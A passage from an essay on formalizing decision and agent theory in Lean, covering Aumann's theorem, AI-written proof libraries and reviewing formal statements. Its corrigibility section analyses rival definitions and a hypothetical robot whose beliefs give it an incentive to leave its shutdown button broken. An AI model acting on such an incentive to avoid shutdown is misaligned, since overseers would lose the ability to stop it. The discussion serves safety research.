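The safety condition excludes nothing either, since *q* can be *p* itself. Requiring *q* ≻ *p* would at least mean that the AI's most preferred lotteries carry no risk of catastrophe. But the better lottery might not be available, so the AI could still choose a risky one even when it had safer options.

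So once continuity is repaired, every expected utility maximizer is aligned under this definition, including one that prefers catastrophes to every other outcome. The definition compiles and its parts have sensible names, so a reader who looked only at the names would probably accept it.

Li also claims that reward models learned from consistent comparisons have complete and transitive preferences, but declares this as an axiom instead of proving it. The axiom is false because, in the code, a model's preferences follow its utility function only by default, and a user can replace them. For example, a model that prefers *p* to *q* and makes no other comparisons fits a dataset containing only that comparison. The axiom implies that this model's preferences are complete, which they aren't, and Lean can prove anything from that contradiction. Li's utility theorem doesn't need the axiom, but a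 later proof that used it wouldn't establish its conclusion.

Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a project that runs it as an automatic test on all 56 of its declarations. The test doesn't catch assumptions stated as hypotheses of a theorem. For instance, *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) covers more advanced representation theorems, by Wakker and by Debreu and Koopmans, and uses only Lean's standard axioms. But its versions take the deep constructions as hypotheses, so the hardest part of the mathematics remains to be formalized. The code labels these hypotheses clearly, and unlike a false axiom, a false hypothesis affects only the theorems that assume it.

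### Aumann's agreement theorem

The economist Robert Aumann published his agreement theorem in 1976. According to the summary that accompanies Aumann (1999), *Agreeing to Disagree*, the theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

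The usual model has a finite set of possible states. Each person has a partition of the states into cells and learns only which cell contains the true state. Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and *E* is the event that the true state is 1 or 4.

| Person | Cells | Probability of *E* in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | ½ and ½ |
| Bob | {1, 2, 3} and {4} | ⅓ and 1 |

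If the true state is 1, Ann gives *E* a probability of ½ and Bob gives it ⅓. Ann knows Bob's probability because she knows the state is 1 or 2, and he would give ⅓ in either. Bob knows Ann's because she gives ½ in every state. They can still disagree because Bob's probability isn't common knowledge. As far as Bob knows, the state could be 3, in which case Ann would consider 4 possible, and in state 4 Bob would be certain of *E*.

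Now suppose Bob announces ⅓, which rules out state 4 for both of them. If the state were 3, Ann would now give *E* a probability of 0. She announces ½ instead, so Bob rules out state 3 as well. He is left with states 1 and 2 and also moves to ½.

The proof starts with the cells that contain the true state and keeps adding overlapping cells until no cell of either person crosses the boundary of the resulting set, *C*. Whatever is common knowledge holds throughout *C*. If Ann's posterior for *E* is common knowledge, it therefore has the same value, *a*, in each of her cells in *C*. *E* then has a fraction *a* of the probability of each of these cells, and so of *C* as a whole. The same argument applies to Bob's posterior, *b*. Since Ann and Bob share a prior, there is only one such fraction for *C*, so *a* = *b*.

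### What AxiomProver contributed

In 2026, Chen, Eltschig, Kominers, Ono and Zhang used AxiomProver, the system that solved the Putnam problems, to formalize Aumann's agreement theorem for *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*. Axiom Math's repository *Agree to Disagree* contains the inputs and outputs for this theorem and a second one, which replaces knowledge with *p*-belief (giving something a probability of at least *p*) and allows a disagreement that shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 1. People cleaned up the proof of Aumann's theorem by hand for the final version but left the prover's proof of the second theorem unchanged. The repository's description doesn't indicate how much they rewrote.

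What the formalization revealed is harder to establish. *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the system flagged an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. Kominers, an economist at Harvard, told Lichtenberg that the proof "was implicitly relying on more than people realized", but that his colleagues were unsurprised and thought Aumann knew this. The headline is overstated, since the short argument above is a complete proof once the model is specified.

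Lichtenberg doesn't state the assumption precisely, but a reader's comment on Aaronson's *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* does. According to the comment, the two people don't need the same prior, as long as both priors give *E* the same probability conditional on *C*. This is correct, but it restates the conclusion, because by the argument above, Ann's posterior is her prior probability of *E* given *C*, and likewise for Bob. The weaker assumption does show exactly where the proof uses the common prior. Aaronson asked the reader what the formalization had taught anyone, since people have understood for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior.

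The philosopher Lederman had already identified, without Lean, four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his one-sentence version of the theorem leaves out, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. For example, it must be common knowledge what the common prior is, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. The partition model builds in these assumptions, so formalizing the theorem in that model can't expose them.

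Lean's conventions can hide an assumption. Textbook versions usually require certain cells to have positive probability, because otherwise a posterior involves dividing by zero. Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so a formal version could drop the requirement and still be provable. If *C* had probability 0, Ann and Bob would "agree" on 0 only because of this convention.

### Two definitions of corrigibility

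People agree on the standard model for Aumann's theorem, but not on what corrigibility should include. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out two well-known definitions. For Soares and colleagues (2015), a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, preserves safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and tends to repair them if they break. Thornley's definition is less demanding in some ways. It requires the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, and not to try to prevent or cause the pressing.

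Here is one way to write Thornley's second requirement and the repair requirement of Soares and colleagues as conditions on an action:

```
import Mathlib

structure ButtonProblem (A : Type) where
  usual : A          -- what the agent would ordinarily do
  pPress : A → ℝ     -- chance that someone presses the button
  broken : Prop
  repairs : A → Prop

def LeavesPressingAlone {A : Type} (D : ButtonProblem A) (a : A) : Prop :=
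  D.pPress a = D.pPress D.usual

def RepairsIfBroken {A : Type} (D : ButtonProblem A) (a : A) : Prop :=
  D.broken → D.repairs a
```

Suppose a delivery robot finds that its shutdown button is broken. It can deliver a package immediately, as it ordinarily does, or repair the button first and deliver late. Nobody can press the button while it is broken. If the robot repairs it, the operator presses it with probability 0.1, and pressing it shuts the robot down.

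Delivering at once leaves the chance of pressing at 0, which meets the first condition but fails the second. Repairing meets the second condition but raises the chance to 0.1, which fails the first. Neither action meets both conditions, so on this reading the two definitions conflict, even though both are meant to describe a robot that people can turn off.

Thornley might object that a robot can repair a button without *trying* to cause anyone to press it. Among robots that make the repair, one could distinguish those that are trying from those that aren't by asking whether they would still make it if they knew that nobody would ever press the button.

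One robot always repairs broken buttons, and the other maximizes expected value. The second robot gets 1 for a prompt delivery and 0.9 for a late one, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the delivery would do harm worth −5, in which case the operator would press the button. Delivering at once is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and repairing first is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If nobody would ever press the button, repairing first would be worth only 0.31, less than delivering at once, so the robot repairs the button so that the operator can press it.

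| Robot | Leaves the chance of pressing alone | Would act the same if nobody pressed | Repairs the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delivers at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always repairs first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximizes expected value, as above | No | No | Yes |

The third robot illustrates the idea behind *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot that knows its estimate of utility may be wrong has an incentive to let a human switch it off. The incentive depends on the robot's beliefs. If programmers mistakenly made this robot certain that deliveries are harmless, it would assign immediate delivery a value of 1 and leave the button broken. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) therefore proposes a stronger requirement, that the system have no incentive to disable its shutdown module, and a small incentive to keep it, even under many possible errors in its prior.

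*Revisiting the shutdown problem* proposes its own version. It drops the rule against causing shutdown, because an agent that expects to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to turn it off. It also requires good behavior only in specified circumstances *C*. All three robots would meet its condition against preventing shutdown requests. A theorem using this definition would have to specify *C*, because every agent meets the requirements if *C* is empty. The human preferences in Li's definition cause the same problem.

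### What exists in Lean

A search of arXiv found no machine-checked theorem about corrigibility. The nearest result it found, in Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake*, concerns commitment. Ondras formalized a wrapper that binds AI agents to the action they announce, and proved that in games where everyone gains from cooperating but defecting is less risky, announcing cooperation does at least as well as announcing defection, whatever the others do. The theorem assumes a trustworthy oracle. Ondras defines what that means and gives one example that meets the definition and one that doesn't. *Applied Modeling Lib*, apparently the successor to Garg's EconCSLib, lists alignment among its subjects, but its summary doesn't mention corrigibility.

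Several pen-and-paper theorems look easy enough to formalize. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities guarantees corrigibility in a one-round game where an assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for the human, or shut itself off. The paper defines a switch as working in a given state if waiting and then receiving the human's "off" command leads to an off state. But it defines the off states as all states that follow either the assistant's own shutdown or a human "off" command after waiting, so every switch works by definition.

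As written, the definition counts every switch as working, because whatever state follows the human's command counts as an off state, even if the assistant is still running. Anyone who tried to construct a broken switch in Lean would notice this immediately. Specifying the off states independently would fix the definition, and the theorem may well still hold.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) is further from a formal result. It proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting down and placing the shutdown button outside an inner sandbox but inside an outer one. Its informal theorem is that nobody will ever create an AI with dangerous capabilities, given three assumptions: every dangerous AI would come after a weaker one able to break out of the inner sandbox, the weaker AI would then press the button, and people would not push ahead after seeing it do so. A Lean proof from these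 assumptions might take only a few lines, but defining "able to break out" would be much harder.

### Where the effort went

None of these projects seems to have published working hours, so the last column of this table is a judgment from what they produced.

| Theorem | Supporting theory | Proof | Where most of the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Mostly in Mathlib | A few lemmas about mixtures | Proof, though the definitions needed more care |
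| Wakker, Debreu and Koopmans | Deep constructions missing | Derives results from those constructions | Supporting theory, still to be written |
| Aumann's agreement theorem | Finite sums and partitions | Written by AxiomProver, then cleaned up | Choosing the model and its assumptions |
| Corrigibility in small games | Little needed | None found in Lean | Choosing a definition |

Only the second row looks like the DupocBot theorem, where most of the code was needed to supply missing theory. A stronger prover would help little with the last row unless it also helped people choose a definition.

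### Can Lean help compare definitions?

The best reply to the claim that provers are no use here is that people can start formalizing before they settle on a definition. They can write down several rival definitions and use a prover to work out whether one implies another, whether any agent can satisfy all of them, and which is the smallest problem that separates them.

Li did this for independence. Textbooks often state it as a single rule: *p* ≽ *q* exactly when the mixture containing *p* is at least as good as the one containing *q*. Li used separate rules for strict preference and indifference, and proved in Lean that they imply the textbook rule. The converse takes only a few more lines. The two versions are equivalent, so readers can accept the theorem whichever one they prefer.

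Comparisons of this kind take little work. The broken-button problem has two actions, and a prover should need only seconds to confirm that neither meets both conditions. Short proofs also expose each definitional mistake described above, by showing that Li's axioms force indifference, that every lottery satisfies the safety condition, and that every off switch works. Routinely asking for one example that satisfies a definition and one that doesn't would probably have caught all of them. Such tests are not yet routine. Xena warns that AI-generated Lean code needs testing before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases, including the papers OpenAI released in October, nobody has tested it systematically.

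But Lean can compare the rival definitions only after they are stated in a common model. That means giving a formal meaning to "try" in Thornley's definition and to "tend" in the one by Soares and colleagues. Someone who dislikes a counterexample can always reply that the word was formalized incorrectly, and they may be right, as they arguably are about the robot that always repairs its button.

A proof that two definitions differ also doesn't settle which one people should want. Lichtenberg quotes the economist Brian Albrecht making a similar point about antitrust law, where the big disputes "aren't about proving results in a model" but about things like the right definition of a market.

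## What library builders say about reuse, review and speed

People who build libraries care about what others can do with formal code after it compiles. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to a large formalization effort and accept that AI has become very good at proving theorems, but they oppose formalizing everything as fast as possible. They argue that a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is worth little unless someone uses the code to do more mathematics, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem.

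The argument is weaker when a theorem's correctness is in doubt. Avigad and colleagues acknowledge this for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Its written proof is mostly incomprehensible, so the Lean check did much to convince people that the result is correct. New papers on agents also have few expert readers, and Duclaux and colleagues found a wrong example in one of them. So a formal proof in agent theory can be worth having even if nobody reuses it.

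### The discarded sphere-packing code

Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began formalizing the eight-dimensional sphere-packing proof in early 2024. They wanted a readable, reusable proof and a base for later work. According to the Sphere Packing Project's history, Math, Inc. contributed some proofs in late 2025 and then went quiet. On January 30, 2026, the company's chief executive told Hariharan that Gauss had finished the whole proof.

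The team checked that Gauss hadn't changed any definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked for code that might make Lean accept an invalid proof. Everything seemed in order, and they still planned to clean up the code and merge it.

*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss took the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days. Cleaning up the code reduced it to 60,000 lines and was harder than generating the proof. Gauss tended to repeat a pattern instead of turning it into a lemma. It also introduced many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them, which makes the definitions hard for others to use. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and others re-proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2.

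Avigad's *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) describes a further worry that nobody would have much incentive to revise the code if Math, Inc. claimed all the credit. The company promised to help keep it usable, and had already used Gauss to shorten the code for both dimensions from 500,000 lines to about 200,000 (Math, Inc., 2026).

Avigad and colleagues report that by October the team had given up on the cleanup because it was more trouble than it was worth. The team threw the code away and redid the work, still with plenty of help from AI. This is one side's account, and Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral adviser. The second version also used AI, so the episode doesn't show that AI can't write good library code. It suggests that people should settle the definitions and structure before the agents start, because repairing these afterwards can take more work than starting again.

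### The case for formalizing everything now

Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, agrees that Anthropic's Fermat code, with its many special cases, is hard to build on. Compiling it takes about five and a half hours on a 96-core machine. But Asher sees these problems as a reason to hurry. Every large project now builds its own incompatible foundations, so the field keeps repeating the same work.

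The main example is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof is short but relies on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, and one that assumed nothing took 1.2 million, so supporting theory would account for about 97% of the longer version. Line counts for AI-written code are unreliable, as the shortened Riemann proof showed, but even if the longer version shrank tenfold, most of it would still be supporting theory.

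Asher wants one public library that defines each concept once and proves each result once. He endorses the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. launched on September 8, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines. At the Fermat run's rate per line, the output tokens would cost about $230 million. But that figure is for code like the Fermat proof, which Asher and his critics agree is hard to reuse.

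Both sides want a coherent library and disagree mostly about what a poor first version would do. Avigad and colleagues think it would be worse than none, because it could use up money and goodwill and discourage people from doing the work properly. Few people are formalizing agent theory, so there are fewer people to discourage. A bad definition could still do damage if later papers adopted it simply because it came first.

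A newer project tests whether formalizations written quickly can also be reused. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, published on November 4, presents a 16-million-line version of a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. Axiom built it as a single library that other projects can import, with tags linking each Lean declaration to the original text. The library is too new for anyone to know how much others will reuse it. Axiom's AI agents also started from a text that mathematicians had been organizing since 2005. Agent theory has no comparable reference, so someone would first have to decide how its definitions fit together.

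### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build quickly without giving up reuse. It is a Lean library in which AI agents write all the code and people decide what it should contain. It launched in July 2026, according to Lean's timeline, with support from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative. Its main rules are:

- People write and review roadmaps, which set out the mathematics to formalize. AI agents write the Lean code and review each other's contributions.
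- People also write the review instructions. These tell the AI reviewers to look for wrong formalizations, empty statements, and difficulties that a contribution has moved elsewhere instead of solving.
- A contribution can normally add at most 3,000 lines, and a new file can have at most 1,250.
- The library follows Mathlib's design decisions but doesn't send code to Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors may adapt whatever they find useful.
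- Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code.

Tau Ceti concentrates on established theory and leaves recent research to other projects. It promises to remove material if that is needed to make room for a student's project. It aims for correct, reusable code and leaves finding the clearest presentation to people.

The library has grown quickly. By November, the file that states the classification of finite simple groups imported over 250,000 lines of the library, according to Xena. Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists nine packages that depend on the library, though this overstates outside use because two of them are versions of Hex, another Lean FRO project. The current themes in the Lean FRO's roadmap include partial differential equations and reductive algebraic groups. The roadmap has nothing on provability or games, but researchers in agent theory could propose their own.

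Tau Ceti treats AI-written definitions as untrustworthy at first and expects trust to grow as agents prove more theorems about them. For example, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem, in 43.1 million lines described in Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). If the agents had left a group out or defined it wrongly, the formal statement would probably have been false.

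The same test suits provability, about which logicians already know many theorems, better than a disputed concept like corrigibility.

### Verifying a paper or building a library

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor wrote *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* mainly for the many mathematicians who only want to know whether their own theorem is correct. According to the guide, a basic set of prompts can now formalize any paper that is under 150 pages and self-contained apart from results in Mathlib. They needed special workflows when they began in February and March 2026.

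The guide explains that code quality hardly matters in a one-off verification, where the author's job is to make sure that the theorem Lean checked is the intended one. Quality matters a great deal in a library because other people have to build on the code and maintain it.

The group both verifies papers and builds libraries. Taylor reports that more than a dozen colleagues have verified papers. Muñoz-Lahoz started a library for Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, and completed the core theory within two months. Taylor lets an AI work with little guidance when he wants to check a theorem quickly, but guides the definitions and statements himself when he wants to explore how a proof or a field fits together.

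The guide's basic prompts cover only the simple case of a paper that is self-contained apart from Mathlib. Li's expected utility theorem meets this condition, but a paper on DupocBot typically doesn't, because Mathlib lacks the theory of provability. The user would have to import Foundation or ask the agents to build the missing theory.

### How a checked proof can prove the wrong thing

The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal spheres in three dimensions is denser than π/√18. Formalizing its proof took about 20 work-years, by Hales's estimate. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) use this formalization to show how even a careful project can prove something slightly different from what people intended.

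The formal theorem bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*. The constant *c* may depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement has one constant for all packings. For any single packing, *c*/*r* still vanishes as *r* grows, so the weaker version is enough for the usual conjecture, but it doesn't give a common bound for all packings in a ball of a given size.

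It is easy to make a similar mistake with DupocBot. Suppose that, for each program on some list, arithmetic proves that the program always cooperates. Then for every such program there is a threshold above which DupocBot cooperates with it. If the list is infinite, it doesn't follow that one threshold works for all of them, because a proof of at most *k* symbols can't mention a program whose name is longer than *k* symbols. Swapping "for every program" and "there is a threshold" would turn a true theorem into a false one.

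The mismatch can also be much larger. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its papers in October, and Xena notes that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume it did.

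In other cases the written and formal proofs use different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to its written proof. That would leave the written proof unchecked, though Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the result is correct.

### How reviewers test a statement

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a reviewer has to read in the ten results OpenAI released in August 2026, which came with 20.6 megabytes of formal proofs. The statements took up 55.6 kilobytes, about a quarter of one percent of the total. But they introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of relying on Mathlib's, and a reviewer has to compare each of these with its usual meaning. According to OpenAI's records, AI agents did the review.

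One of the ten results, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture of Connes, was still in dispute four weeks later. A critic claimed that its groups lack a required property, that every conjugacy class except that of the identity is infinite. Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that a specialist had publicly read the 223-line statement and settled the matter. But they report that the statement defines this property in the standard way. If so, Lean's check of the proof already rules out that objection, and a specialist only needs to examine the other definitions.

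The practices of these groups suggest a procedure for reviewing a formal theorem:

1. Find the main theorem in the code and compare it with the main theorem in the paper.
2. List the definitions that don't come from an established library. Where the library has its own version, use that or prove that the two agree.
3. Check the order of the quantifiers, the range of objects that the theorem covers, and any encoding of programs or machines.
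4. Compile the code in an isolated environment, and confirm that it uses only the permitted axioms.
5. Prove some familiar consequences of the new definitions.

The fourth step can be difficult for very large proofs. When Kevin Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat code, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes.

Reading statements takes practice, but less than writing proofs does. Liehr and colleagues trained their group with a game. They asked an AI for two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle mistake, and tried to identify the incorrect one.

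Kallel and El Louadi argue that a person must always make the final judgment. Comparing an informal claim with a formal one mechanically would require a formal version of the informal claim, and that version would also have to be checked for faithfulness. This is a good argument about kernels, which can only compare formal objects. It doesn't rule out AI reviewers, which can read both the paper and the code, though they can misread both. Planting mistakes, as in the game, would be one way to measure how many they catch. Tau Ceti has prototype systems in which human and AI judges compare the quality of reviews.

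DeMillo and Lipton (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that people come to trust a theorem by reading, criticizing and using it, and that mass-produced proofs will overwhelm the limited attention people have for this. This is a real danger for agent foundations, a field so small that a few hundred machine-written theorems could be more than its experts can read. Shared definitions would at least reduce how much they have to read.

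### When a library pays for itself

Suppose a theorem costs *a* to formalize on its own and *b* with a library that costs *L* to build. Formalizing *n* theorems costs *na* without the library and *L* + *nb* with it, so the library breaks even when

*n* = *L*/(*a* − *b*).

In an invented example, formalizing one theorem about programs that search for proofs without a library costs $9,000 for AI agents and $1,000 for a person to review the definitions. With a library, those costs fall to $900 and $100, but the library itself costs $20,000 for agents and $25,000 for the people who design and review it.

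| Invented case | *L* | *a* | *b* | Theorems needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting costs | $45,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 5 |
| AI work costs a tenth as much | $27,000 | $1,900 | $190 | 16 |
| AI work is free | $25,000 | $1,000 | $100 | 28 |
| AI work and human work on the library both cost a tenth as much | $4,500 | $1,900 | $190 | 3 |

Cheaper provers raise the break-even point here because they reduce the saving on each theorem by a larger proportion than the cost of the library, which is mostly human work. If every cost fell by the same factor, the break-even point wouldn't move. Even if AI work were free, the library would eventually pay for itself, because it saves $900 of human review per theorem. Tau Ceti's approach is closest to the last row, since its agents do much of the design and review that people would otherwise do.

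Libraries also need maintenance because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. If maintenance costs $5,000 a year in the second case, where the library saves $1,710 per theorem, the field must formalize three theorems a year just to cover it. At five theorems a year, the library takes about seven and a half years to pay for itself, and at 20 a year it takes eleven months. A small field may therefore do better with one-off proofs, even when a library would make each theorem much cheaper to formalize.

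The calculation is more favorable to libraries in agent theory for two reasons. First, one project can produce many theorems. Once Duclaux and colleagues had the much larger shared theory, they needed about 20,000 lines for the outcomes of 78 matchups, or roughly 260 lines each. Second, the first project has to write most of its supporting theory regardless, so the relevant *L* may be only the extra cost of making that code reusable. If that extra cost were $9,000, one further theorem would recover it at the starting costs. The extra cost can be much higher if nobody plans for reuse from the start, as with the sphere-packing code.

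The formula leaves out what people learn by changing a proof. Lee describes a project led by Terence Tao that formalized a theorem with a bound of 2*K*^12. Someone later lowered the exponent to 11 by changing one constant. Updating the formal proof seems to have been fairly easy, because Lean shows which steps a change breaks. Someone could also try to lower the degree of the degree-16 polynomial in the DupocBot proof, which might reduce the proof-length limit at which two copies of DupocBot are known to cooperate.

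Theorems from other fields also count toward *n*. Logicians can use a library on provability, and computer scientists can use one on Turing machines, so uses in agent theory alone don't have to justify all the work of building them. An evaluator for programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma has far fewer potential users, and a one-off version may be enough until several groups need it.
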